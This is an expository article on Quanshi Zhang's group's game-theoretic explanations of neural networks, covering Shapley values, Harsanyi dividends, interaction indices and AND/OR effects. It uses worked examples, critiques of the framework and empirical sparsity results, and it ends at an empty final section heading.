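# Shapley and Harsanyi interactions as explanations of neural networks: the framework of Quanshi Zhang's group

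## Masked inputs, Shapley values and earlier measures of interaction

A Shapley value measures how much one part of an input contributes to a model's output, and an interaction measures how much several parts contribute together beyond what they contribute separately. Both ideas come from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who work together might divide what they earn. Researchers in explainable AI have borrowed both to try to work out why a trained neural network gives a particular output.

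Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has built a system for explaining neural networks through interactions. Its stated aim, in Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, is to extract "explicit and countable concepts" from what a network has learned. The method takes one input, such as a sentence, and writes the network's output on it as a sum of the effects of single words, pairs of words and larger groups. These effects belong to the network as a whole, which distinguishes the approach from work on individual neurons and circuits, usually called mechanistic interpretability. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, grant that such a sum is "not the only possible representation" of what a network does, and describe it as a projection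 of the network's inference onto interactions.

### Turning a network into a game

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a function v that assigns a reward to every subset of them. To treat a network as a game, the researcher divides the input into n input variables, such as words, phrases or patches of an image. These variables are the players, and N is the set of all of them. For each subset S, the researcher builds a masked input in which the variables in S keep their values and every other variable takes a fixed baseline value that represents its absence. The network's output on that masked input is v(S). With ten variables, there are 2^10 = 1,024 masked inputs to run, one for each subset.

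How a variable is masked depends on the kind of input. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs*, replace each masked word with a vector of zeros. Zhang, Ren and Lou pick out meaningful phrases by hand and replace the embedding of every token in a masked phrase (the vector by which a language model represents that token) with a baseline embedding. For images, they mask inside the network, at an early layer. They divide the layer's feature map into 25 blocks, use the ten with the largest average activation as the variables, and replace each masked block with a baseline vector. The other fifteen blocks are left unchanged. For motorbikes given as point clouds (sets of points in three-dimensional space), they move the points of a masked part to the centre of the cloud. It is less clear what it means for a word or patch to be missing from a network's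 input than for a player to be missing from a game, as Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, and a poor baseline can create effects of its own.

The reward also has to be a single number. For a classifier, the group usually uses the log odds of the correct class, log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability the network gives that class. For a language model, p is the probability of the next token it predicts. Log odds are 0 at p = 0.5 and have no upper or lower limit, so effects can keep adding up, whereas a probability cannot exceed 1. Zhang, Xie and colleagues instead used the raw class score, before its conversion into a probability. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) subtract the output on the fully masked input, so that v(∅) =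 0 and v(N) is the difference between the outputs on the whole input and the fully masked one.

The researcher makes all of these choices. Dividing the same sentence into different phrases, or choosing a different baseline, defines a different game for the same network, with a different list of effects.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing v(N) among the players in 1953. Put the variables in some order, add them one at a time, and credit each with the change in output at the moment it comes in. Then average the credits over all n! orders. As a formula:

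φ(i) = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of orderings of the variables in which exactly the members of the set S come before variable i. The second is the marginal contribution of i to S.

Take a small game with three variables, writing v(12) for the output when the network sees only variables 1 and 2. Let v(1) = 1, v(2) = 2, v(3) = 0, v(12) = 6, v(13) = 1, v(23) = 1 and v(123) = 11. There are six orders:

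| Order of adding | Credit to 1 | Credit to 2 | Credit to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 10 | 2 | −1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 1.5 |

The three Shapley values add up to 11, the full output. Variable 3 adds nothing on its own or when only variable 1 is present, lowers the output by 1 when only variable 2 is present, and raises it by 5 when both are present. Its Shapley value is the weighted average of these four effects, 1.5.

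The Shapley value is appealing because it is the only rule that has all four of the following properties. Linearity means that if one game is the sum of two others, a variable's value in it is the sum of its values in those two. The dummy property means that a variable i that always adds exactly v({i}), whatever else is present, gets the value v({i}). Symmetry means that two variables get equal values if they add the same amount to every set containing neither of them. Efficiency means that the values of all the variables add up to v(N).

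### What a score for each word leaves out

Huiqi Deng, a researcher on several of the group's papers, illustrated a limit of single-word scores in a short talk, *Unified Explanation of DNN Inference Logic & Representation* (2025). The example used the words "never", "fails" and "impress", as in a film that never fails to impress. Deng treats the double negation as a joint effect of all three words, which no score for a single word can express.

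For example, suppose a sentiment classifier gives +2 to "impress" alone, −2 to "impress" with either "never" or "fails", +2 to all three words, and 0 to any set without "impress". The Shapley value of each word is ⅔. A reader who saw only these scores would think each word was mildly positive, and couldn't tell that masking only "fails" changes the output from +2 to −2.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, make a related point with a toy function for recognising a study room:

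f = 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book

The book, the desk and the lamp each count as 1 if they are in the scene and 0 if they aren't. With all three present, the network's output is 5, of which 3 comes from the book alone and 2 from the three objects together. The Shapley value splits the joint 2 equally, so the book gets 3⅔ and the desk and the lamp get ⅔ each. A second network that added 3⅔ for a book, ⅔ for a desk and ⅔ for a lamp would have the same Shapley values. But removing the lamp would lower the second network's output by only ⅔, compared with 2 for the first.

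Deng and colleagues accept the Shapley value's equal split of joint effects. They argue that a fair method should credit a variable with all of its independent effect and divide each joint effect fully among only the variables that take part in it. The Shapley value meets both conditions. Occlusion-1, a cruder method that scores each variable by the drop in output when only that variable is removed, does not. It gives the book 5, the desk 2 and the lamp 2, a total of 9 for an output of 5. The Shapley value's division is therefore fair, but reporting only each variable's total loses information about the separate effects.

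### Two indices for sets of variables

The obvious remedy is to give scores to sets as well. Game theorists had a tool for this, the discrete derivative of v with respect to a set S, taken in the presence of some other variables T:

Δ_S v(T) = Σ over L ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(L ∪ T)

For a pair i and j, this is v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T), the change in i's marginal contribution when j is added to the context T. It is zero if the two variables don't interact in that context. The two main proposals differ in how they combine these values over the possible contexts.

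Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens gave axioms for the older one, the Shapley interaction index, in 1999. Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche (2018) restate it in *An interaction index for multichoice games*. With s and t for the sizes of S and T:

I(S) = Σ over T ⊆ N∖S of [ (n − t − s)! t! / (n − s + 1)! ] · Δ_S v(T)

The weights again come from random orders. If we merge the members of S into one player and put the players in random order, the weight on the derivative at T is the probability that T is the set of players before the merged one. When S is a single variable, the weighted average of the derivatives is the Shapley value.

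The index satisfies linearity, symmetry and a version of the dummy property on which a dummy variable has no interaction with anything. A recursive property distinguishes it from other indices that satisfy these three. For any member j of S, the index of S equals the index of the remaining set computed with j always present, minus the same index computed with j always absent. For a pair, the index is the change in one variable's Shapley value when the other goes from absent to present.

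Efficiency holds only for the single variables. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Faith-Shap* that it can't hold in general once larger sets are included, because the single scores already add up to the whole output and the scores of all the larger sets would have to sum to zero. In the study room, the single scores add up to 5, each of the three pairs gets 1, and the triple gets 2. The total is 10 but the output is 5, so the scores taken together can't be read as shares of the output.

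Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, wanted shares. Their index begins with a choice of k, the largest set size to which it gives a score:

I_k(S) = Δ_S v(∅), if |S| < k

I_k(S) = (k/n) Σ over T ⊆ N∖S of Δ_S v(T) / C(n − 1, t), if |S| = k

Here C(n − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t items from n − 1. Sets smaller than k are assigned their joint effect with all other variables masked, while sets of exactly k variables are assigned their joint effect averaged over contexts. When k = 1, the first line never applies and the second is the Shapley value.

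This index keeps linearity, dummy and symmetry but replaces the recursive property with full efficiency, which requires the scores of all sets up to size k to add up to v(N). Those four properties don't determine a unique index for sets, so Dhamdhere and colleagues added a fifth, interaction distribution. It applies to games whose value is a fixed amount when all members of a set T are present and zero otherwise. In such a game, any proper subset of T with fewer than k members must score zero. They proved that their index is the only one with all five properties.

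On the study room with k = 2, the book gets 3, the desk and the lamp get 0, and each pair gets ⅔, which gives the correct total of 5. The desk and the lamp have a joint score of ⅔, although they do nothing without the book, because the index assigns the effect of the triple to sets of size k. Tsai and colleagues object that this favours the largest sets too heavily and distorts the scores of both small and large sets. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge the mixing and note that it shrinks as k grows, though the explanation gets longer. With k = 3 the mixing disappears in this example, and the book gets 3, the triple gets 2, and every other set gets 0.

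For their own index, Faith-Shap, Tsai and colleagues instead look for the scores whose sums come closest to v(S) over all subsets S, and then impose the four Shapley properties on the result. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, demand a stricter fit. They argue that game-theoretic axioms are not enough to explain a network, and that the effects should also reproduce its output on all 2^n masked inputs and be few enough for a person to read.

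### How the group's measures developed

At first, Zhang, Xie and colleagues considered the 2^n separate values of the Grabisch–Roubens index too many to compute, so they looked for a single number to summarize all the interactions inside a set of variables A. Their coalition measure, B([A]), is the Shapley value of A when its members enter the game as one player, minus the sum of the members' Shapley values when each plays without the others. Positive and negative interactions inside A can cancel in B([A]), so they also defined T([A]), the difference between the largest and smallest total Shapley values that splitting A into smaller coalitions can give.

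That paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2021. By October 2020 the group had also described a second measure, the multi-order interaction, in *Game-Theoretic Interactions of Different Orders* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020). This measure applies only to pairs of variables and separates a pair's joint effect according to how many other variables are present.

In 2021, Ren, Li and colleagues moved to a complete list of interactions by applying Harsanyi dividends to networks. John Harsanyi had introduced the dividend into game theory in 1963. The dividend of a set S is the part of v(S) that the smaller subsets of S don't account for. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021) gave formulas linking multi-order interactions to both the dividend and the Shapley interaction index. In 2023, Ren, Gao and colleagues used the name "interaction primitives" for the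 "causal patterns" of 2021, but kept the same formula.

In April 2023 Li and Zhang added OR interactions to the framework. A Harsanyi dividend describes an AND relation: "take", "it" and "easy" mean "calm down" only when all three words are present. An OR interaction describes cases like "this movie is boring and disappointing", where either adjective is enough to make the review negative. In their August 2026 restatement, Zhang, Ren and Lou call both kinds "symbolic interactions" and apply them to image classifiers, a point-cloud network and language models of up to 14 billion parameters. They fit the effects instead of computing them directly from the dividend formula. The fit looks for the AND and OR effects with the smallest total size that still match the network's output on every masked input to within a small tolerance.

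## What is proved about Harsanyi dividends and multi-order interactions

The Harsanyi dividend of a set S is an alternating sum of the outputs on S and its subsets:

I(S) = Σ over L ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(L)

The Harsanyi dividend of a single variable is v(1), because v(∅) = 0. For a pair, it is the pair's output minus the output of each member alone. For three variables, it is v(123) − v(12) − v(13) − v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3).

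The earlier game, with v(1) = 1, v(2) = 2, v(3) = 0, v(12) = 6, v(13) = 1, v(23) = 1 and v(123) = 11, has dividends I(1) = 1, I(2) = 2, I(3) = 0, I(12) = 3, I(13) = 0, I(23) = −1 and I(123) = 6. The dividends of the smaller sets sum to 1 + 2 + 0 + 3 + 0 − 1 = 5, and the triple's dividend is the remaining 6 of the full output of 11.

The formula in Li and Zhang's 2023 note has a misprint inside the sum, where v(S) should be v(L). With v(S), the positive and negative terms would cancel, and every non-empty set would have an effect of zero.

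### Exact matching and uniqueness

In the 2021 paper that brought dividends to neural networks, Ren and colleagues ask for effects that add up correctly on every masked input, and not only on the whole one:

v(S) = Σ over L ⊆ S of I(L), for every S ⊆ N

This is a system of 2^n equations in 2^n unknowns, and it is easy to solve if we start with the smallest sets. The empty set gives I(∅) = 0. Each single variable then has an equation with one unknown, so I(1) = 1 and I(2) = 2. The equation for the pair 12 is 6 = 1 + 2 + I(12), so I(12) = 3. When we reach a set S, we already know every term in its equation except I(S), so I(S) can take only one value. Exactly one list of effects therefore matches all the masked outputs.

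We can check that the alternating sum produces this list by substituting the formula for each I(L) into the right-hand side and finding the coefficient of each v(K). If S has m more variables than K, then C(m, j) sets contain K, lie inside S and have j of the extra variables. Their signs alternate with j, so the coefficient of v(K) is Σ (−1)^j C(m, j) = (1 − 1)^m. This is zero unless m = 0, so only v(S) remains.

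We can therefore use the list to predict how masking changes the output. Masking variable 3 removes every effect that involves it. These effects sum to 0 + 0 − 1 + 6 = 5, so the output falls from 11 to 6, which is v(12).

A set's dividend corrects for what its smaller subsets have already contributed, so its sign can be misleading. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of three variables are present and 0 otherwise. Each pair has a dividend of 1, and the triple has a dividend of 1 − 3 = −2. The −2 cancels the surplus from counting three pairs, while adding the third variable to the other two leaves the output at 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues found the same −2 when they computed the Shapley interaction index of this game, and they call it "non-intuitive".

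### The seven axioms

Ren and colleagues also prove that the dividend has seven properties familiar from game theory:

- Efficiency: the dividends of all sets add up to v(N).
- Linearity: if one game is the sum of two others, its dividends are the sums of theirs.
- Dummy: a variable that always adds exactly its own output has no joint effect with any other variables.
- Symmetry: two variables that add the same amount to every set containing neither of them have equal dividends with any given set of other variables.
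- Anonymity: renumbering the variables doesn't change the effects.
- Recursive: the dividend of S with i added is the dividend of S computed with i always present, minus the dividend of S computed with i absent.
- Interaction distribution: if the output is c when all of T is present and 0 otherwise, then T has the dividend c and every other set has 0.

Some of these seven properties follow from others, so they are not seven independent points in the dividend's favour. Efficiency is exact matching applied to the whole input. Symmetry follows from anonymity by swapping the two variables. Linearity and interaction distribution together determine the dividend, because any game with v(∅) = 0 is a sum of all-or-nothing games like the one in the interaction distribution property.

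That last property is also stronger here than the axiom of the same name that Dhamdhere and colleagues used. Their axiom only bars some smaller subsets of T from getting a share of the joint effect, while this one requires the whole effect to stay with the set that produces it, which is close to assuming the dividend from the start. Ren and colleagues take the axioms as a sign of the measure's "trustworthiness", but the axioms add little to the definition.

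### From dividends to the older indices

By exact matching, any game is a sum of dividends I(R), each counted only when every member of R is present. The older indices are all linear, so we can find how they relate to the dividend by working out how each one weights a single I(R).

In the random orders behind the Shapley value, the amount I(R) arrives with the last member of R. Every member is equally likely to be last, so each gets an equal share:

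φ(i) = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of I(S ∪ {i}) / (|S| + 1)

Variable 1 gets 1 + 3/2 + 0 + 6/3 = 4.5, the same as the average over the six orders.

For the joint effect of a set T in the presence of other variables S, the discrete derivative collects the dividends of T together with any part of S:

Δ_T v(S) = Σ over L ⊆ S of I(T ∪ L)

With variable 3 present, for example, the joint effect of 1 and 2 is 3 + 6 = 9. The Shapley interaction index merges T into one player and averages this derivative over random orders. The amount I(S ∪ T) counts only if all of S comes before the merged player, which has probability 1/(|S| + 1). So the index of T is

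Σ over S ⊆ N∖T of I(S ∪ T) / (|S| + 1)

and the pair 12 gets 3 + 6/2 = 6.

The Shapley-Taylor index keeps the k members of T separate and takes the derivative at the set of variables that come before all of them. I(S ∪ T) counts only if the members of T come last in S ∪ T, which has probability 1/C(|S| + k, k). With k = 2, the pair 12 gets 3 + 6/3 = 5. Sets with fewer than k members get their own dividends. If k = n, the only set of size k is N itself, and no variables lie outside it, so the index equals the Harsanyi dividend for every set.

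Deng and colleagues prove that fourteen methods for scoring single variables also redistribute such effects, or finer pieces of them, and differ mainly in the share of each effect they assign to each variable. For example, multiplying the input by its gradient leaves out joint effects.

### Multi-order interactions

Both indices combine a pair's joint effects in small and large contexts into one number. In their 2020 note, Zhang and colleagues keep the contexts apart by size:

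I^(m)(i, j) = the average of Δ_{ij} v(T) over all T ⊆ N∖{i, j} with exactly m members

The context size m runs from 0 to n − 2. In their example, two eyes in a photograph of a face may interact differently when the network is also given the rest of the face. The interaction measures effects that need few other pixels when m is small, and effects that depend on much more of the image when m is large.

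For variables 1 and 2, the interaction is 3 with nothing else present and 9 with variable 3 present. The plain average is 6, which is again the Shapley interaction index. The plain average equals the index for any n, because in a random order the merged pair is equally likely to have any number of variables before it from 0 to n − 2.

A game from Tsai and colleagues shows that the Shapley interaction index can be zero even when players interact. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1, and friction subtracts 0.1 for each pair, so v(S) = |S| − 0.1 · C(|S|, 2) for two or more people, and 0 otherwise. From the definition, the interaction of any two people is 1.9 when nobody else is there, −1.1 when one other person is, and −0.1 in each of the eight larger context sizes. The index is the average of these ten values, which is exactly zero.

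The Shapley-Taylor index with k = 2 is a weighted average of the same numbers. There are C(n − 2, m) contexts of size m, and the index gives each of them the weight 2/[n · C(n − 1, m)]. Multiplying the two gives

I_2({i, j}) = Σ from m = 0 to n − 2 of [2(n − 1 − m) / (n(n − 1))] · I^(m)(i, j)

With three variables, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the pair 12 gets 2 + 3 = 5, as before. Small contexts get more weight. Zhang and colleagues list an "efficiency property" for their measure, in which the single outputs and the weighted interactions add up to the full output. They use half these weights but count each pair twice, as (i, j) and (j, i), so their property is the efficiency axiom of the Shapley-Taylor index with k = 2.

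The 2020 note also comes very close to the dividend. Zhang and colleagues point out that I^(m) still mixes effects of different sizes, since a context of two variables also contains the smaller contexts. To separate them, they define

R_T(i, j) = Σ over T′ ⊆ T of (−1)^(|T| − |T′|) · Δ_{ij} v(T′)

and write J^(m) for its average over all T of size m. Though they don't give it the name, R_T(i, j) is the Harsanyi dividend of T ∪ {i, j}. The two measures are related by

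I^(m)(i, j) = Σ from p = 0 to m of C(m, p) · J^(p)(i, j)

For the pair 12, J^(0) = 3 and J^(1) = 6, which gives I^(1) = 9. The printed note has "p choose m" where it should have "m choose p". The printed form is zero whenever p is smaller than m, and would make I^(1) equal to 6. The note's formula for R_T also has v(S) instead of v(T′).

### Different axioms, different indices

The axioms of linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency don't determine a unique interaction index for sets, so the choice of index depends on which axioms are added. Tsai and colleagues find both earlier additions, the recursive axiom and interaction distribution, less natural than the original four. They also object that the recursive axiom mainly serves to guarantee uniqueness.

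Their own Faith-Shap relies on closeness of fit instead. The fit minimises a weighted sum of squared errors over all subsets, and it must be exact for the empty set and for N. The resulting formula is also a combination of dividends, so it is easy to compare with the others on the running example:

| Set | Harsanyi dividend | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 | Faith-Shap, k = 2 |
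|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 12 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 13 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 23 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 123 | 6 | 6 | none | none |
| Total | 11 | 28 | 11 | 11 |

The last two columns both have to distribute the triple's 6 among smaller sets. The Shapley-Taylor scores reproduce the output for each single variable exactly but overshoot by 2 on every pair. The Faith-Shap scores are off by 1 on each of these six inputs, which halves the total squared error. To achieve this closer fit, Faith-Shap gives variable 3 a score of −1, although that variable produces 0 alone.

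In the game with eleven people, Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor give the pairs scores of opposite sign. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair about −0.09, close to the 1 and −0.1 in the game's rule. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, since nobody can do the task alone, and each pair +0.1. If the friction rises to 0.2 per pair, the full team produces nothing and every Shapley-Taylor score is zero, while Faith-Shap still gives 0.95 and about −0.19. Tsai and colleagues have the better argument here, at least for a reader who wants a short summary of how the game behaves across all team sizes.

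The two indices agree again when k = n. Faith-Shap can then fit every subset exactly, and only the dividends do that, so its scores must be the dividends. The indices therefore differ in how they shorten the list of 2^n effects. The group keeps the full list, so it doesn't have to choose between them, and hopes that most of the entries will be negligible.

### Who proved these results first

Most of these formulas predate their use on neural networks. Li and Zhang credit Harsanyi's 1963 paper with both efficiency and the link to the Shapley value, and Ren and colleagues also credit it with the link.

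The main source for the remaining results is *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions* (2000), by Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens. They start from the fact that any set function has a unique expansion in dividends, known in combinatorics as the Möbius transform, and cite Hammer and Rudeanu for the equivalent statement about polynomials. They also give the formula for the discrete derivative in terms of dividends, which Ren and colleagues later present as their own theorem. Grabisch and colleagues credit the link between dividends and the Shapley interaction index to Grabisch's 1997 paper.

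The Shapley-Taylor link is more recent but still predates the group's proof. Dhamdhere and colleagues derive it in an appendix, as a step in deriving the closed formula for their index. Ren and colleagues prove all these links in full, but their new contribution was using dividends to explain a network. The group also introduced the definition of multi-order interactions.

### What exact matching establishes about a network

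The proof of exact matching works for any table of 2^n numbers with v(∅) = 0, whether they come from a trained network, an untrained one or a random number generator. In *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, Gevaert and Saeys (2024) call this result the inclusion-exclusion principle and state it for arbitrary functions on the subsets of a finite set.

Ren and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that the effects faithfully represent the network's "inference logic". They arrange the effects in a causal graph with the input variables at the bottom, one node for each set in the middle and the output on top. They use "causal" for the mathematical relation between the network's input and output, which they distinguish from real causes in the data. But the middle nodes don't correspond to anything inside the network. Two networks that compute in entirely different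 ways will have the same dividends if they give the same outputs on the masked inputs. Exact matching also can't show that a baseline is good, because it holds for every baseline.

The list is also unique only among lists in which every effect has the AND form. Grabisch's *Bases and transforms of set functions* describes other families of functions, such as parity functions, that can serve as building blocks in the same way. Li and Zhang prove that a list of only OR interactions can also match every masked output, and that it too is unique. The Shapley interaction index also loses no information if its values are known for all the sets. Grabisch and colleagues give the formulas for converting these values back into dividends. For the pair 12, subtracting half the triple's score from the pair's gives 6 − 3 = 3.

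The group's answer to this depends on sparsity. In their 2023 paper on "interaction primitives", Ren and colleagues call proving sparsity the "core task". They require not only exact matching but also that few effects be large and that the large ones recur across inputs of the same class.

Sparsity is a real constraint, because even simple functions can fail it. In the game with eleven people, each pair has a dividend of 1.9, each group of three has −3, each group of four has +4, and so on up to −11 for the whole team. Only the eleven individuals have a dividend of zero, which leaves 2,036 non-zero dividends. Together they match every output exactly, but the game's rule can be stated in two sentences.

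## Whether a few interactions account for a trained network's output

The obvious place to test a list of effects is a function whose structure we already know. Ren and colleagues did this in their 2021 paper on dividends. One of their functions, from a collection called Add-Mul, is

y = x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆

where each variable is 1 or 0. They took the three products as the true patterns. For a function with m true patterns, they picked the m sets with the strongest effects and compared the two lists. The score is the number of sets on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them.

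| Test | Harsanyi dividend | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 | Shapley-Taylor, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-Mul functions | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| A second collection of functions | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Five-layer network trained on AND-OR functions | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

The scores of 1.00 were guaranteed in advance, because a product of 0–1 variables is an AND relation and the dividends of a sum of different products are those products. The Shapley interaction index measures something different, so it can rank sets differently. For y = x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₁x₄, it gives variable 1 a score of 1.5 (half of each product), which is more than the 1 it gives each pair.

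The trained network is a better test because it learned its function from examples. The dividends still identified nearly all the true patterns, though their advantage over the Shapley interaction index was much smaller than on Add-Mul.

Ren and colleagues also report an "unfaithfulness" score, the average squared difference between the network's output on a masked input and the sum of the interaction scores that apply to that input. Other methods scored from about 35 to hundreds of millions. Dividends scored practically zero because, as already described, they match the output exactly except for rounding error.

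### Adding OR effects

Some simple rules look complicated when we write them with AND effects only. Suppose the output is 1 when at least one of three variables is present:

x₁ OR x₂ OR x₃ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃

An OR of three variables can be written as one OR effect or as seven AND effects, and an OR of ten variables takes 1,023 AND effects. Ren and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on "interaction primitives", give the example of a network that recognises the sky from any one of many blue patches.

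Li and Zhang get OR effects by swapping the roles of "present" and "masked" in the dividend formula. For a non-empty set S,

I_OR(S) = − Σ over L ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(N∖L)

To use both kinds of effect, they split the output on every masked input into two parts, v(T) = v_AND(T) + v_OR(T), and compute AND effects from the first part and OR effects from the second. Any split reproduces the network's outputs, so they look for the one that minimizes the sum of the absolute effects, an L1 penalty that tends to push weak effects to zero. In the example above, the sum is 7 if the whole output goes into the AND part and 1 if it goes into the OR part, so minimizing the sum selects the single OR effect.

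They also let the effects miss each output by a small amount, such as 5% of the difference between the outputs on the whole input and on the fully masked input. This tolerance matters because errors build up in large sets. The dividend of a set of s variables adds and subtracts 2^s outputs, so if each output contains independent noise with variance σ², the dividend's noise has variance 2^s·σ². For a set of ten variables, the typical error is 32 times as large as in a single output.

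Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* that the split between AND and OR effects is ambiguous. They give the example of a function with three AND terms and the term "x₄ OR x₅". We can describe it with three AND effects and one OR effect, or rewrite the OR as x₄ + x₅ − x₄x₅ and use six AND effects. The L1 penalty favours the shorter description here, but for a real network we have no such formula to check the answer against.

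They also fitted the same network twice, using the same sentence but different starting points. The network was BERT, an early language model from Google, adapted to judge the sentiment of film reviews. Only 21% of the 100 strongest AND effects and the 100 strongest OR effects were the same in both runs.

The list of interactions for a sentence depends partly on where the fit started. Chen and colleagues attribute this to local minima, solutions that no small change can improve, but the L1 problem is convex, so any local minimum is as good as the best solution. Either many different splits tie for the smallest total, or the runs stopped too early.

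Their remedy is to fit several networks together. For each set, the main penalty applies only to its strongest effect in any of the networks, so an effect that one network already has adds little to the penalty when it appears in the others. This raises the overlap between the networks' lists, but that overlap isn't evidence that the networks share effects, because the penalty favors shared effects.

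### How many effects there are

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues published counts of salient effects for a wide range of models. They used 1,000 photographs for the image classifiers, 100 sentences for the language models and 100 motorbikes for the point-cloud network. Ten variables give 2,048 possible effects, half of them AND and half OR. They call an effect salient if it exceeds their tolerance, which is 2% of the average difference between a model's outputs on whole and fully masked inputs.

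The average number of salient effects per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1, depending on the model, and was fairly stable across model sizes. The 100 strongest effects, plus a constant, reproduced the outputs on the 1,024 masked inputs with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match. That is about one effect for every ten outputs, so these effects compress the network's behaviour on these inputs. The result is weaker evidence that they can predict outputs, because the fit had already used all 1,024 outputs.

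Since the fit is designed to find sparse lists, it should find lists sparser than the plain dividends. But the penalty can't produce a sparse list for every function. With 2,048 effects and 1,024 outputs to match, an L1 fit can set about half of the effects to zero for any function. Reducing the number of nonzero effects to fewer than 80 requires some regularity in the network's outputs.

In their 2021 paper, Ren and colleagues argued against fitting the effects directly, because numbers chosen only to fit well may not mean anything. They left the dividends' values unchanged and removed the least useful dividends one at a time. For most networks, 10 to 100 dividends were enough to approximate the output.

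Better evidence comes from a paper outside the group, *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Berkeley. They computed plain dividends for two BERT models, one for sentiment and one for multiple-choice questions, and for a tree-based model for diagnosing breast cancer. In the sentiment model, the words "never" and "fails" in "never fails to impress" had strong negative effects separately and a strong positive effect together, which reflects the double negation. Masking "never" moved the output from +0.98 to −0.96.

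About 20 variables give about a million possible effects, and a few thousand of these, well under 1%, were enough for an R² close to 1 in all three models. So sparsity doesn't depend on OR effects or on an L1 penalty. Most of the important effects belonged to small sets of variables, but a few thousand effects for one input are still far too many for a person to read.

The choice of baseline is harder to defend. Ren and colleagues adjusted their baseline values to make the effects sparser, which didn't reduce accuracy because the effects match the network's output exactly whatever the baseline. On a dataset of television news, the adjusted baselines gave fewer strong effects than the variables' average values did. Ren and colleagues kept each baseline within a tenth of a standard deviation of the average, which left little room for tuning. Still, sparsity depends partly on the baseline, and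 a researcher who searched more widely could probably get a shorter list of strong effects from the same network.

Masking is also a problem because all but one of the 1,024 inputs have something missing, and the network may not have been trained on anything like them. An effect might then describe how the network reacts to blank patches rather than how it processes the picture. Ren and colleagues reply in their 2023 paper that real objects are often partly hidden, and that a well-trained network should handle this. Their reply is reasonable for photographs, but less so for a sentence in which the same artificial vector replaces several words.

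### Whether the same effects recur

The group itself warned in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) that the effects might be "just a mathematical game without clear meanings". Li and Zhang argued that if an effect represents something the network has learned, it should also appear in other inputs of the same class and in other networks trained for the same task, and it should push the output in a consistent direction. They found this pattern in most of their experiments, with about 20 to 80 salient effects per input, but did not prove that it must occur.

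Zhang and colleagues tested whether the same salient effects recur across inputs, using 50 photographs of people wearing glasses from the CelebA dataset. They divided each face into nine labelled parts. The 100 most common salient effects covered 83.0% of the salient effects in an average photograph. For motorbikes from the ShapeNet dataset, also with nine parts, the figure was 68.7%. A random choice of 100 effects would cover only about 10%, so the recurrence is substantial. However, they seem to have tested the list of common effects on the same images they built it from. The method also needs parts that match across inputs, such as the left eye in every face, so it is hard to apply to sentences, which rarely share the same ten words.

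The researchers trained two copies of an image classifier on separate halves of a dataset. For single variables, more than 70% of the total effect in one copy came from effects that the other copy shared. For sets of six variables, the share was about 33%. The effects of small sets therefore seem to reflect something more general about the task, while many effects of larger sets are specific to one network.

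In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (June 2026) compared pairs of language models on 20 prompts from each of two datasets, choosing ten words per prompt. They counted an effect as shared if both models had it with the same sign. On average, models had 2 to 22 shared effects and 58 to 78 unshared ones. The shared effects were stronger and usually involved fewer words.

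They also report that shared effects account for 61–77% of the output among the more advanced models, but this figure depends on letting positive and negative effects cancel. They sum the shared effects and the other effects separately, then compare the two totals. Suppose the shared effects add up to 2, and the others are +5 and −4.5. The others total only 0.5, so the shared effects count as 80% of the output, even though each of the others is more than twice as large as the shared total.

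It is also unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the models rather than from the fitting. At most about 28% of a model's effects were shared, close to the 21% that Chen and colleagues found when they fitted one model twice. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and cutoffs. But until repeated fits of one model agree, we can't assume that an unshared effect is a real difference between two models.

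### The sparsity theorem

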